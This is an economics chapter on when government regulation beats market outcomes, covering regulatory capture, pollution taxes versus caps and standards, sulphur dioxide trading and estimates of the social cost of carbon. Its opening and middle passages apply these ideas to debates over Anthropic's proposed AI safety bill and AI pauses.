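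According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic's bill would have let evaluators work without a licence and overridden some state laws. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, a bill already under discussion. Mowshowitz was not sure the bill was better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

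Amodei proposed stricter rules on all these points in his November essay. The government would test models itself or license others to do it, and could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable. States could go further than federal law in most areas, and complying with federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits. Because these rules would restrict Anthropic's own research, they are hard to explain as an attempt to burden only its rivals.

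The change is less conclusive for two reasons. Democrats had won control of Congress earlier that month and calls for new restrictions were growing, so Anthropic may have expected stricter rules whatever it said. A joint slowdown could also suit a company already near the front. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would appeal both to a company trapped in a race and to a leader hoping to keep its lead.

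The revised bill should provide better evidence than either essay. If Anthropic lobbies for a text that lets the government stop Anthropic's own training runs and leaves stricter state laws in force, it will be hard to argue that the company only wants rules that suit it. If the final text keeps the essay's language about danger but restores the limits in the leaked draft, Sacks's accusation will look much stronger.

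## Deciding whether intervention would do better than the market

Critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that suit Anthropic, and economists have long suspected firms in many other industries of the same thing. A market failure means that a better outcome is possible, but a real government may not achieve it. Officials may set the wrong limit, spend more on enforcing it than it saves, or write it to please the firms they regulate. Government failure occurs when intervention leaves people worse off than the market failure did.

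### The comparison to make

Let *R* be the loss that remains after owners, victims and courts have done what they can. A rule has three costs of its own: *A* is the cost of administering it, *E* is the average loss from setting it wrongly, and *K* is the waste when private interests bend it to their own ends. Intervention is worthwhile if

*R > A + E + K*

In the example of the factory and the town, the lowest possible burden was $1,500 a day, reached by cutting three tonnes of soot. An owner who bore a fifth of the damage would cut only one tonne, so the burden would be $2,100 and *R* would be $600. Suppose the government overestimates the damage and orders a cut of five tonnes. Inspections and paperwork cost $150 a day. The factory also persuades officials to add a licence requirement that wastes another $100 a day by keeping out a more efficient rival.

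Now suppose lawsuits had already made the factory cut two tonnes. *R* would then be only $200, and the same rule would do more harm than good.

| Dollars per day | Owner already cuts one tonne | Lawsuits already force a cut of two tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Burden without the rule | 2,100 | 1,700 |
| Burden when the factory cuts five tonnes | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Administration | 150 | 150 |
| Waste from the licence requirement | 100 | 100 |
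| Total burden with the rule | 1,950 | 1,950 |
| Gain from the rule | 150 | −250 |

In the second case, even a perfectly set limit would do worse than the market, because administration and the licence requirement cost more than the $200 it could save. In the first case, an imperfect limit could still do better than the market, but only if the error were not too large. Ordering five tonnes instead of three costs $200, while banning soot altogether would cost $600.

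According to Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana approach" in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). People who take this approach compare an existing arrangement with an ideal one, find a difference and conclude that the existing arrangement is inefficient. Demsetz thought they should compare it with other arrangements that could really exist, and choose the one likely to come closest to the ideal.

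Demsetz named three mistakes that the nirvana approach encourages. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to assume that the government must do better because the market does badly. The "free lunch" fallacy is to forget that improvements have costs, such as inspectors' wages. The "people could be different" fallacy is to rely on people behaving better than they do.

In *The Failure of Market Failure*, Zerbe and McCurdy (1999) also object to using market failure as a test of when governments should act. Bargaining always takes time or money, so some possible gains always go unrealised. Nearly every market therefore fails the test, and governments cannot use it to decide which ones to regulate. But Demsetz's argument applies equally to people who distrust governments. Showing that regulators are slow and open to influence does not show that an unregulated market would do better.

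### Rules that industries want

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Stigler thought industries often preferred protection to money because newcomers would claim a share of the money. Limits on oil imports, for example, cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, though the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash.

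Railways gained from weight limits on trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the country, limits on four-wheel trucks were stricter in states where railway journeys were short and trucks could more easily take the railways' business. But limits were also looser where roads were better, as one would expect if states were partly trying to protect their roads.

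Small groups can win such favours because each member gains a lot while each person who pays loses little. *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) gives the example of American peanut farming from 1982 to 1987. Quotas, import restrictions and price supports brought the average peanut farmer $11,100 a year and cost each consumer $1.23. They moved $255 million a year from consumers to farmers and wasted another $34 million. Only the $34 million belongs in *K*, because the $255 million that consumers lost was a gain to farmers.

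Stigler recognised that some regulation hurts the industry it covers, but considered this exceptional. Later economists have been more cautious. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Sam Peltzman's view that even rules that improve health or safety can weaken competition. Large drug companies can more easily afford the tests that American law requires than small ones can, and the cost of complying with banking rules after the 2008 crisis led many small banks to close. The benefits of such rules may still outweigh the harm to competition.

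### Why polluters may prefer a quota to a tax

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1975 that a pollution limit can make polluters richer. Suppose many identical firms each make 10 units of a product a day at a cost of $10 a unit, and competition keeps the price at $10. The firms can pollute less only by producing less. If the government limits each firm to eight units, the product becomes scarcer and the price rises to $13, while the cost per unit rises only to $10.50.

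The government could get the same cut with a tax. If the eighth unit adds $6.50 to a firm's costs and sells for $13, a tax of $6.50 a unit will stop the firm from making a ninth.

| Per firm | No policy | Limit of eight units | Tax of $6.50 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units made per day | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Price | $10 | $13 | $13 |
| Cost per unit, before tax | $10 | $10.50 | $10.50 |
| Tax per unit | 0 | 0 | $6.50 |
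| Profit per day | 0 | $20 | −$32 |

The firms prefer the limit to the tax, and even to no policy. Yet pollution falls just as much under the limit as under the tax, so firms' support for a limit does not prove that it is useless. Yohe adds in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* that economists may also have good reasons to prefer a quota when costs are uncertain.

The extra profit lasts only if something keeps new firms out. Keohane and colleagues point out that American law has often set much stricter pollution limits for new plants than for old ones. This protects existing firms and can even increase pollution by giving them a reason to keep old, dirty plants open.

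The evidence that firms profit from such rules is weak. One study found that limits on cotton dust in factories raised the share prices of cotton producers, but Keohane and colleagues note that a more thorough study found the opposite. Firms also don't always support rules that would help them. Legislators with a paper manufacturer in their district voted against water-pollution controls whether or not the manufacturer would have gained an advantage over its competitors.

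### Whether firms look further ahead than governments

*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) applies this scepticism to artificial intelligence. It argues that politicians have little reason to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside their own country and after the next election. They have stronger reasons to use AI in weapons and to protect organised groups, such as copyright holders. Governments regulated nuclear technology strictly, but they still built enormous arsenals while civilian nuclear power stagnated.

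Even successful campaigns can backfire. In the 1970s, environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US agencies study the effects of projects before approving them. Tabarrok complains that oil and gas projects now have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack, so a law meant to protect the environment slows the move to clean energy.

Tabarrok also argues that firms take better account of the future than governments do, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn in later years, and a politician about to leave office has nothing comparable to sell. For example, a farmer about to retire might be able to add $30,000 to the last harvest by exhausting the soil, but doing so would lower the farm's income by $2,000 in every later year. At an interest rate of 5%, buyers would pay $40,000 less for the farm, so the farmer would be $10,000 better off looking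 after the soil.

But the price of the farm reflects only what its next owner can expect to earn. If the farm's fertiliser poisons a river, buyers will pay less for the land only if they expect the people downstream to make them pay for the damage. Share prices also leave out harm to outsiders. If an AI company is worth $1 trillion, a launch that adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction costs its shareholders about $10 billion in expected value. In the earlier example, the same launch cost the world's population $80 trillion. Asset prices therefore give firms a reason to plan for the long term but not to protect outsiders. Tabarrok accepts that firms' incentives are badly flawed, and doubts only that governments can be trusted to improve them.

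People who replied to Tabarrok's essay thought it was too pessimistic about politicians. One commenter argued that democracy would be useless if representatives cared only about themselves, and that voters' interests extend beyond the next election. Seth Herd added that officials have children and grandchildren, and that few of them yet understood the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

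Some economists who usually favour free markets make an exception for AI. Governments in rich countries have cleaned up the air in most cities, partly because they could measure it. Global pollution is harder to control because countries have to cooperate, and politicians have little reason to act on harm that is decades away. AI has these problems too. People also disagree deeply about whether the harm will happen at all, and competition could keep companies racing even if they saw the danger.

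This argument shows that *R* may be enormous, but each step that makes the problem harder for markets to solve also makes it harder for governments. One proposal for avoiding both difficulties is to let AI companies agree among themselves to slow down. Critics reply that each company would have a strong incentive to break the agreement, and supporters concede that the companies could become too powerful.

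Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with proposals that large companies might be able to escape, told Tabarrok that supporters of AI regulation already know how often regulation goes wrong. He compared regulating AI to risky surgery on a patient who would probably die without it, and favoured specific rules, such as making companies publish what their internal systems can do. Richard Ngo objected that some of the proposed controls could lead to catastrophe, either by producing totalitarian government or by relying on governments that might be worse than companies at making AI safe.

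Kokotajlo and Barnett then discussed how much a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save lives overall. About 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.7% chance of killing everyone, so a pause would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo guessed that it would reduce the risk by at least 10 points if it came at the right time. Barnett, who put the whole risk at not much more than 10%, thought a pause might reduce it by enough but was sceptical about how it would make AI safer.

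The 0.7% figure is based on the assumption that AI would stop people dying as soon as it arrived, and it leaves out future generations. Both choices make a pause look worse. But the calculation still shows that the two disagree about how much safer a year's work would make AI. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on that, and both can accept that there is a market failure.

### What US air-pollution law achieved

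The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its later amendments gave the federal government most of the responsibility for controlling air pollution. Between 1980 and 2019, concentrations of the six most common pollutants fell by an average of 69%, while the American economy nearly tripled.

EPA's *Retrospective Study* compared the years from 1970 to 1990 with a model of the same period without the Clean Air Act's pollution controls. In the model, 205,000 more Americans had died early by 1990. In all three of its studies of the whole Act, EPA estimated that the benefits exceeded the costs.

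Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act*, reviewed more than three dozen studies by economists and were more cautious. Critics of EPA's studies had objected that they credited the Act with every improvement in air quality since 1970, some of which might have happened anyway. Totals can also conceal rules whose costs exceed their benefits. Suppose one rule costs $1 billion and brings benefits of $20 billion, while another costs $5 billion and brings $1 billion. Together they have net benefits of $15 billion, but repealing the second would raise that to $19 billion.

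Aldy and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet reliably compare the total benefits and costs of the Clean Air Act. Economists had never rigorously examined the results of some of its main provisions, including limits on car exhaust. The best evidence comes from individual programmes, where researchers could compare the results with EPA's predictions.

| Programme | EPA's forecast | Later estimate |
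|---|---|---|
| Summer limits on nitrogen oxides in eastern states | Fewer than 700 early deaths prevented a year | About 2,000 prevented a year |
| National trading of sulphur dioxide permits | Saves $700 million to $1 billion a year compared with a uniform standard | Saved about $200 million in 2002 |

The sulphur programme, which aimed to reduce acid rain, cost power companies significantly less than experts had predicted. Much of the difference came from cheap low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, which railways could deliver more easily after the government deregulated them. The low cost was therefore partly luck, and is weak evidence that regulators generally overestimate the cost of their rules. Permit trading provided less of the saving than predicted, partly because state electricity regulators encouraged some plants to install expensive equipment instead of buying permits.

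The sulphur programme also shows how much harm a design error can do. It treated a tonne of sulphur dioxide as equally harmful everywhere, but plants in thinly populated western areas sold permits to plants near eastern cities, where emissions harmed more people. Aldy and colleagues report an estimate that these trades added about $2 billion a year to health damage, compared with allowing no trading.

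Some air-pollution goals may cost more than they are worth. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics cites a forecast by a research office of Congress that meeting EPA's goal for urban smog could cost more than $13 billion a year and bring less than $3.5 billion in benefits. The nitrogen oxides programme shows that such forecasts can greatly underestimate benefits. But even if the benefits were three times as large as predicted, they would come to less than $10.5 billion, still below the predicted cost. The courts have ruled that EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air-quality standards, which makes it more likely to set goals that cost more than they are worth.

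### Why DuPont supported a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and Aldy and colleagues count the phase-out among the Clean Air Act's clear successes. The two largest producers, DuPont and Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries, supported a ban, largely because, according to Keohane and colleagues, they were better placed than their rivals to develop substitutes.

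Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from CFCs and has invented a substitute that costs more to make. Few customers will buy the substitute while CFCs are on sale. If a ban would let the company earn $30 million a year from the substitute, it would gain $20 million a year from the ban, even if it didn't care about the ozone layer. A rival with no substitute would lose its whole CFC business, so it has a strong reason to object.

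DuPont's support for the ban doesn't by itself show its motive, because a company worried about the ozone layer would have supported the ban too. Its position on permits is better evidence. DuPont wanted the government to give existing producers tradable permits for free, and opposed an auction. A given number of permits would protect the ozone layer equally well under either method, but free permits would be worth a great deal of money to DuPont. The company may still have cared about the harm, but its preference for free permits is hard to explain without private interest.

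Refiners also followed their own interests when the government reduced the lead in petrol in the 1980s. Companies with large refineries could remove lead cheaply and supported the government's permit system, while those with smaller refineries strongly opposed it.

Firms are most likely to support a rule when it costs their rivals more than it costs them, or when it creates a market for something they can sell. Their support can help a government pass a good rule, but the government still needs to check the rule's benefits. It should be especially wary of the details that decide which firms profit, such as free permits and exemptions.

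### Conditions for intervening

Intervention is justified when all of these conditions hold:

- The harm falls on people outside the decision, and the firm would continue even if it understood the harm fully.
- A large loss remains after allowing for the owners' own stakes, bargaining, lawsuits and reputation.
- The government knows enough about the harm and the cost of preventing it that its likely mistakes would cost less than the loss it is trying to remove.
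- The government can detect violations and stop the harmful activity from simply moving to other firms or countries.
- The rule would still do more good than harm after firms and politicians have tried to bend it to their own ends.
- No other realistic option would do better, including a simpler rule, stronger liability or the repeal of a subsidy that encourages the harm.

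## Choosing between a tax, a cap and a standard, and setting the level

A standard limits each firm's emissions or specifies the equipment it must install. A tax or a cap with tradable permits works indirectly, by putting a price on the harm and letting each firm find its own cheapest way to cut pollution.

### Two firms that must cut 80 tonnes

Suppose two firms each emit 100 tonnes a year, and the government wants to cut the total from 200 tonnes to 120. Firm A's marginal abatement cost is $*q* when it has cut *q* tonnes, and firm B's is $3*q*. Cutting *q* tonnes therefore costs A $*q*²/2 in total and B $3*q*²/2.

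If a standard makes each firm cut 40 tonnes, A spends $800 and B spends $2,400, for a total of $3,200. But B's last tonne costs $120 and A's only $40, so the same total cut would cost less if A cut more and B cut less. The total cost is lowest when A cuts 60 tonnes and B cuts 20, where the last tonne costs each firm $60. The total is then $2,400, a quarter less than under the standard.

A government that knew both firms' costs could order those cuts directly, but governments rarely know them, and firms have a reason to exaggerate them. A tax of $60 a tonne gives the same result without that knowledge, because each firm cuts every tonne that costs it less than $60 to cut and pays the tax on the rest.

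Baumol and Oates (1971) proved in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* that a uniform tax can meet any target for total pollution at the lowest cost. If emissions stay too high, the government can raise the tax. This works even if firms don't maximise profit, as long as they keep down the cost of whatever they produce. Baumol and Oates cite one comparison in which taxes would have achieved a given water quality for about half the cost of direct controls.

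Tradable permits produce the same division of cuts. Suppose the government issues 120 one-tonne permits and gives each firm 60. A cuts 60 tonnes, needs only 40 permits and sells the other 20 to B for $60 each.

| Instrument | Cost of the cuts | Total cost to A | Total cost to B | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of 40 tonnes each | $3,200 | $800 | $2,400 | 0 |
| Tax of $60 | $2,400 | $4,200 | $5,400 | $7,200 |
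| Cap, permits free | $2,400 | $600 | $1,800 | 0 |
| Cap, permits auctioned | $2,400 | $4,200 | $5,400 | $7,200 |

Both firms do better with free permits than with the standard. They do worst under the tax or the auction because they also pay for the pollution that remains, even though the cuts cost less than under the standard.

A price also gives firms a reason to keep looking for ways to pollute less. Under the standard, B gains nothing from finding a cheap way to cut a 41st tonne, while under the tax every extra tonne it cuts saves it $60 in tax. This is why Pomerleau and Dolan (2021) argue that carbon pricing's advantage over regulation is greater when technology is changing.

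### What happens when costs are uncertain

A tax and a cap have the same effect on pollution only if the government has predicted firms' costs correctly. If cutting pollution is more expensive than expected, firms facing a tax will cut less than planned, while firms under a cap will cut the planned amount at a higher cost. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out which of these outcomes does more harm.

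Suppose the government plans a cut at which the expected marginal cost and the marginal benefit both equal *p*. Let *x* be the difference between the actual cut and the planned one, and let *θ* be an unexpected change in marginal cost, which averages zero and has variance *σ*². If marginal cost rises by *c* with each extra tonne cut and marginal benefit falls by *b*, then

*marginal cost = p + θ + cx*

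*marginal benefit = p − bx*

A cap keeps *x* at zero. Under a tax of *p*, firms cut until their marginal cost equals *p*, so *x* = −*θ*/*c*. Compared with the planned cut, the net benefit changes by

*−θx − (b + c)x²/2*

Putting −*θ*/*c* in place of *x* gives *θ*²(*c* − *b*)/2*c*². The average of *θ*² is *σ*², so on average

*advantage of the tax = σ²(c − b)/2c²*

The tax is better if marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls, and the cap is better if the reverse is true.

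For the two firms together, *c* is 0.75, because each extra dollar of tax makes A cut one more tonne and B a third of a tonne more. Suppose both firms' marginal costs are equally likely to turn out $15 higher or $15 lower than expected, so *σ*² is 225, and that marginal damage rises slowly with emissions, with *b* at 0.25.

If costs are high, a $60 tax leads firms to cut 60 tonnes instead of the 80 required by the cap. They save $1,350, and the extra pollution does $1,250 of damage. If costs are low, they cut 100 tonnes, which costs them $1,050 more than the cap would and prevents $1,150 more damage. The tax is $100 better than the cap in both cases. If *b* were 3, it would be $450 worse.

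Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't appear in the formula because it affects both instruments equally, unless costs and benefits rise together. If marginal benefits were $5 higher whenever marginal costs were $15 higher, and $5 lower whenever marginal costs were $15 lower, the tax's $100 advantage would disappear, because under the tax firms would cut pollution least when cuts were worth most.

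Weitzman also warned that a tax is more likely than a quantity limit to go disastrously wrong. If the marginal cost of cutting pollution barely rises as firms cut more, a small error in the tax leads them to cut hardly at all or far too much.

### Damage thresholds

The formula assumes that marginal benefit changes smoothly, but some damage begins suddenly. Suppose the only harm from the two firms' pollution is that it could kill the fish in a lake, a loss of $6,000. The next table shows the average benefit of each policy after subtracting the cost of the cuts, with the same uncertainty about costs as before.

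| What kills the fish | Cap of 120 tonnes | Tax of $60 | Tax of $75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any emissions above 120 tonnes | $3,600 | $750 | $2,400 |
| Emissions above an unknown limit, equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 tonnes | $2,400 | $2,550 | $1,800 |

In the first row, a tax of $60 lets emissions reach 140 tonnes when costs are high, which kills the fish. A tax of $75 always saves the fish, but when costs are low it makes the firms cut 40 tonnes more than necessary. The cap saves the fish without requiring unnecessary cuts, whether costs are high or low.

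In the second row, by contrast, each tonne cut lowers the chance of losing the fish by one percentage point, which is worth $60 however much the firms have already cut. Marginal benefit is therefore flat, and the $60 tax beats the cap by $150.

A cap is better than a tax when crossing a known threshold would cause a catastrophe. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering planes to fly would be wasteful, but offering a price for flights might bring too few. If nobody knows where the threshold is, a cap could still be set too high to prevent the catastrophe. Taxes and caps also both need something to measure, which is hard to find for a risk like that from AI.

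### Carbon and hybrid instruments

The harm from carbon dioxide depends on how much has built up in the air over many decades. One year's emissions hardly change that amount, so each additional ton cut in a year brings nearly the same benefit as the one before. For this reason, economists have usually concluded that a tax suits carbon better than a cap.

Karp and Traeger, in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, dispute the usual conclusion that a tax is better than a cap, because changes in technology last. If clean technology improves less than expected, cutting emissions will be expensive both this year and later. Future emissions will then be higher, and a tonne emitted today will do more harm when added to them. Cuts therefore bring greater benefits when they cost more, which favours a cap. Robert Stavins (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Carbon-Pricing Policy*, accepts that this argument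 weakens the usual conclusion and may even reverse it.

A government can also combine a tax and a cap. Suppose it caps the two firms at 120 tonnes but sells extra permits at $67.50 if costs are high, and buys permits back at $52.50 if costs are low. Emissions then vary between 110 and 130 tonnes, compared with 100 to 140 under the tax. In the gentle case, this hybrid beats the plain cap by $100, as much as the tax does, with half the variation in emissions.

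In *Carbon Taxes vs Cap and Trade*, Goulder and Schein found that a tax or a hybrid of this kind had several advantages over a plain cap, including a steadier price. In *Smart Cap* (2021), Karp and Traeger propose a cap that adjusts automatically as the permit price changes. *The Relative Merits of Carbon Pricing Instruments* (2022) concludes that a scheme's details matter more than whether it is a tax or a cap.

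A tax and a cap interact differently with other policies. Under a fixed cap, a subsidy for wind farms may only free permits for other polluters to use, and a company's voluntary cuts can do the same. Under a tax, the emissions reduction from the wind farms remains.

### Sulphur dioxide trading in the United States

The acid-rain programme was the first large test of permit trading. Congress created it in 1990 to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. From 1995 it covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units, and from 2000 it covered about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuelled ones in the continental United States. Power plants received most of their permits free and could sell them or save them for later. Monitors recorded emissions continuously, and plants were fined $2,000 for each ton they emitted without a permit, so almost all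 of them complied.

Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25%. Railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper, which accounted for about a third of the cuts in the early years. Estimates of the savings from trading range from 15% to 90% of the cost of less flexible rules, depending on the rules and years used for comparison.

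Congress aimed to set the cap at roughly the point beyond which further cuts would become much more expensive, rather than by comparing costs with benefits. Some studies at the time predicted that the benefits would about equal the costs, but later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefits were to human health, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that are far deadlier than people had realised. The lakes and forests the programme was meant to protect recovered more slowly than expected.

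The cap was therefore much too loose, but the law did not let EPA tighten it when the new evidence appeared. In 2005 EPA tried to tighten the cap with a separate rule. Permit prices, which had been $273 a ton at EPA's 2004 auction, rose above $1,200 in 2005, partly because companies expected the tighter limit. In July 2008 a court struck the rule down, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. Later rules restricted trading between states, and by the 2012 auction a permit cost 56 cents. Companies that had cut emissions early to sell their spare permits found them almost worthless.

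Because the permits ignored location, trading did more health damage than a system without trading would have. But Chan, Chupp and colleagues estimated in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* that trading did $170 million less health damage in 2002 than a uniform standard allowing the same total emissions would have. A uniform standard also ignores location. A better design would have made plants near large populations give up more permits for each ton they emitted.

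### When a standard or a ban works better

Taxes and permits both require the government to know how much each firm emits. Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby streams. The amount that seeps through the ground is hard to measure, and a tax based on a mine's own estimates would reward it for guessing low. But an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the right equipment.

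A standard can also be better when pollution harms the people nearest to it. Suppose firm B is next to a school, and each tonne it emits does $50 more damage than a tonne from A. B emits 80 tonnes under the $60 tax, compared with 60 under equal cuts. Equal cuts would cost $800 more but prevent $1,000 of the extra damage. A higher tax on B than on A would be better still, but the government would have to estimate the damage at each site and defend the different rates.

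If the government sets a tax on irreversible pollution too low, raising it later won't undo the harm. Chemicals such as DuPont's C8, for example, stay in the environment for a very long time. A ban is most attractive when good substitutes exist, because it then costs users little. In April 2026, BusinessGreen reported that a committee of British MPs had called for a ban on these "forever chemicals" in frying pans and school uniforms, both of which could be made without them.

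Prices also fail when the person choosing the equipment does not pay to run it. Suppose a landlord can spend an extra $400 on a boiler that would save the tenant $100 a year in fuel. A carbon tax might raise that saving to $150, but the landlord still gains nothing unless tenants will pay higher rent for a flat with lower bills. A minimum standard for new boilers solves this by requiring the better one. It may also help with firms that neglect good investments, like the manufacturing plants that turned down half of the energy savings their auditors recommended.

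### Estimating the damage from a tonne of carbon

A Pigouvian tax should equal the damage from one more unit of pollution at the efficient level, which can be much less than the damage from one more unit at today's level. In the example of the factory and the town, the first tonne of soot the factory cuts would prevent $700 of damage. A tax of $700 on every tonne would make the factory cut all six tonnes, while a tax of $350 would make it cut three, which is the efficient amount.

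For carbon dioxide, economists try to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the value today of all the future harm from emitting one more tonne. A reviewer in EPA (2023) describes the calculation in four steps:

1. Project future population, income and emissions.
2. Use a climate model to work out how the extra tonne would change the climate.
3. Put a money value on the resulting damage, such as lost crops and early deaths.
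4. Discount the damage in each future year to its value today.

The discount rate matters so much because most of the harm is far in the future. At 1.5% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $226 today. At 2.5% it counts as $85, and at 7% as little more than $1. People who favour a higher rate point out that money invested today will grow and that future generations will probably be richer. People who favour a lower rate object to giving people's suffering less weight just because they live later.

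In 2023 EPA estimated the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 at $130, $210 or $360 in 2020 dollars, using discount rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5% respectively, according to *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. Its central estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 was $190, compared with $51 in earlier federal analyses (EPA 2024).

Governments also disagree about whose losses to count. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* describes federal guidance from 2003 under which agencies were to focus on effects within the United States and use discount rates of 3% and 7%. In 2017 the first Trump administration told agencies to follow that guidance for carbon. Counting only domestic losses lowers the estimated cost of emissions because most of the harm falls in other countries. If every country did this, no country's carbon price would cover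 the full damage.

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies. The median was $39 a tonne and the mean was $132, because a minority of estimates were very high. The discount rate explained more of the variation than any other modelling choice. Estimates were higher when a model assumed that warming does lasting damage to economic growth. They more than doubled, on average, when a model gave extra weight to poor people's losses.

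Moore and colleagues then surveyed the researchers behind these studies, who thought published estimates were generally too low because they left out some kinds of damage and used high discount rates. Reweighting the estimates to match the experts' views raised the mean to $283, with a 90% range from $32 to $874. The higher mean depends on trusting the experts' judgment about which models are best. Tol's *Meta-emulation* also corrected the literature's assumptions, but that raised the median by only about $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

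New research could move the figure much further. *With the ocean included, the social cost of carbon doubles* (van Deelen, 2026) reports on an attempt to add damage to the seas. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, put the social cost above $1,200. They used changes in global temperature, where earlier researchers had used temperatures in each country, and estimated that one degree of warming lowers world GDP by over 20% in the long run. Trembath and Brown, in *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus*, criticised how readily people had accepted an early version of Bilal and Känzig's paper, because its estimate was far outside the previous range. A leading economics journal published the paper in 2026, but one new method is not enough to settle the level of a tax.

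### Official figures and pricing to meet a target

In May 2025 the White House told federal agencies to stop using the social cost of carbon unless the law required it, and said such cases would be "few to none" (Argus Media, *White House ends use of carbon cost*, 2025). The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) quotes President Trump's complaint that the calculation has logical deficiencies and a poor scientific basis. The estimates are uncertain, but leaving climate damage out of an analysis counts it as zero, which is below almost every published estimate.

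Britain values carbon at the cost of meeting the country's climate targets. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives the official value as £273 for a tonne emitted in 2025, in 2022 prices, rising to £398 by 2050. Officials use these values to judge policies, not to tax firms. For example, they valued the carbon savings from one recent regulation on clean heating at £153 million.

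The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) bases its carbon values on models of how the world could limit warming to 1.5 degrees. It takes the median carbon price for 2040 in those models, £326, and assumes that the value rises by 1.5% a year. It argues that this method is more transparent than the social cost of carbon and relies less on uncertain estimates of damage. But abatement costs are uncertain too. The government's own model gave £576 for 2040, and officials test their results with values 50% higher and lower than the central one.

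Baumol and Oates recommended that, for any pollutant whose damage nobody can measure well, the government choose a target and then find the price that meets it. They admitted that such targets are somewhat arbitrary and advised using them only when pollution is clearly doing great harm and firms can feasibly reduce it. Firms then meet the target at the lowest cost, but the government still doesn't know whether the target is worth that cost.

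The prices polluters actually pay are far lower than most of these figures. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and trading systems, which cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne.

### Who pays and who gets the revenue

In the two-firm example, a $60 tax raises three times as much money as the cuts cost, so how the government uses that money can matter more to people than the cost of the cuts.

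Firms pass on much of a carbon price to their customers. Suppose the price is $50 a tonne, and a country has equal numbers of poorer and richer households.

| | Poorer household | Richer household |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $25,000 | $150,000 |
| Emissions from what it buys | 10 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Extra cost | $500 | $1,500 |
| Extra cost as a share of income | 2% | 1% |
| Equal payment from the revenue | $1,000 | $1,000 |
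| Net effect | +$500 | −$500 |

The carbon price alone takes a larger share of the poorer household's income, but the payment leaves that household better off overall. Both households still save $50 for each tonne of emissions they avoid. These figures are averages, and some households would still lose money, such as a poor family that drives a long way to work.

The government could instead use the revenue to cut taxes on wages or investment. Those taxes discourage work and saving, so cutting them reduces the overall cost of the policy, although richer people may get most of the benefit. Pomerleau and Dolan conclude that a carbon tax that funds these cuts costs less than equally effective regulation. They also note that researchers know much less about who bears the cost of regulations. A standard also raises prices but brings in no revenue to compensate people.

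Giving permits away has a similar drawback. A company that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it, so it may raise its prices as if it had bought the permit, and its shareholders keep the extra money. Congress worried less about this in the sulphur programme because regulators then set electricity prices according to companies' costs and were expected to pass the permits' value on to customers. Free permits also helped to win political support, but the government gave up auction revenue that could have paid for tax cuts.

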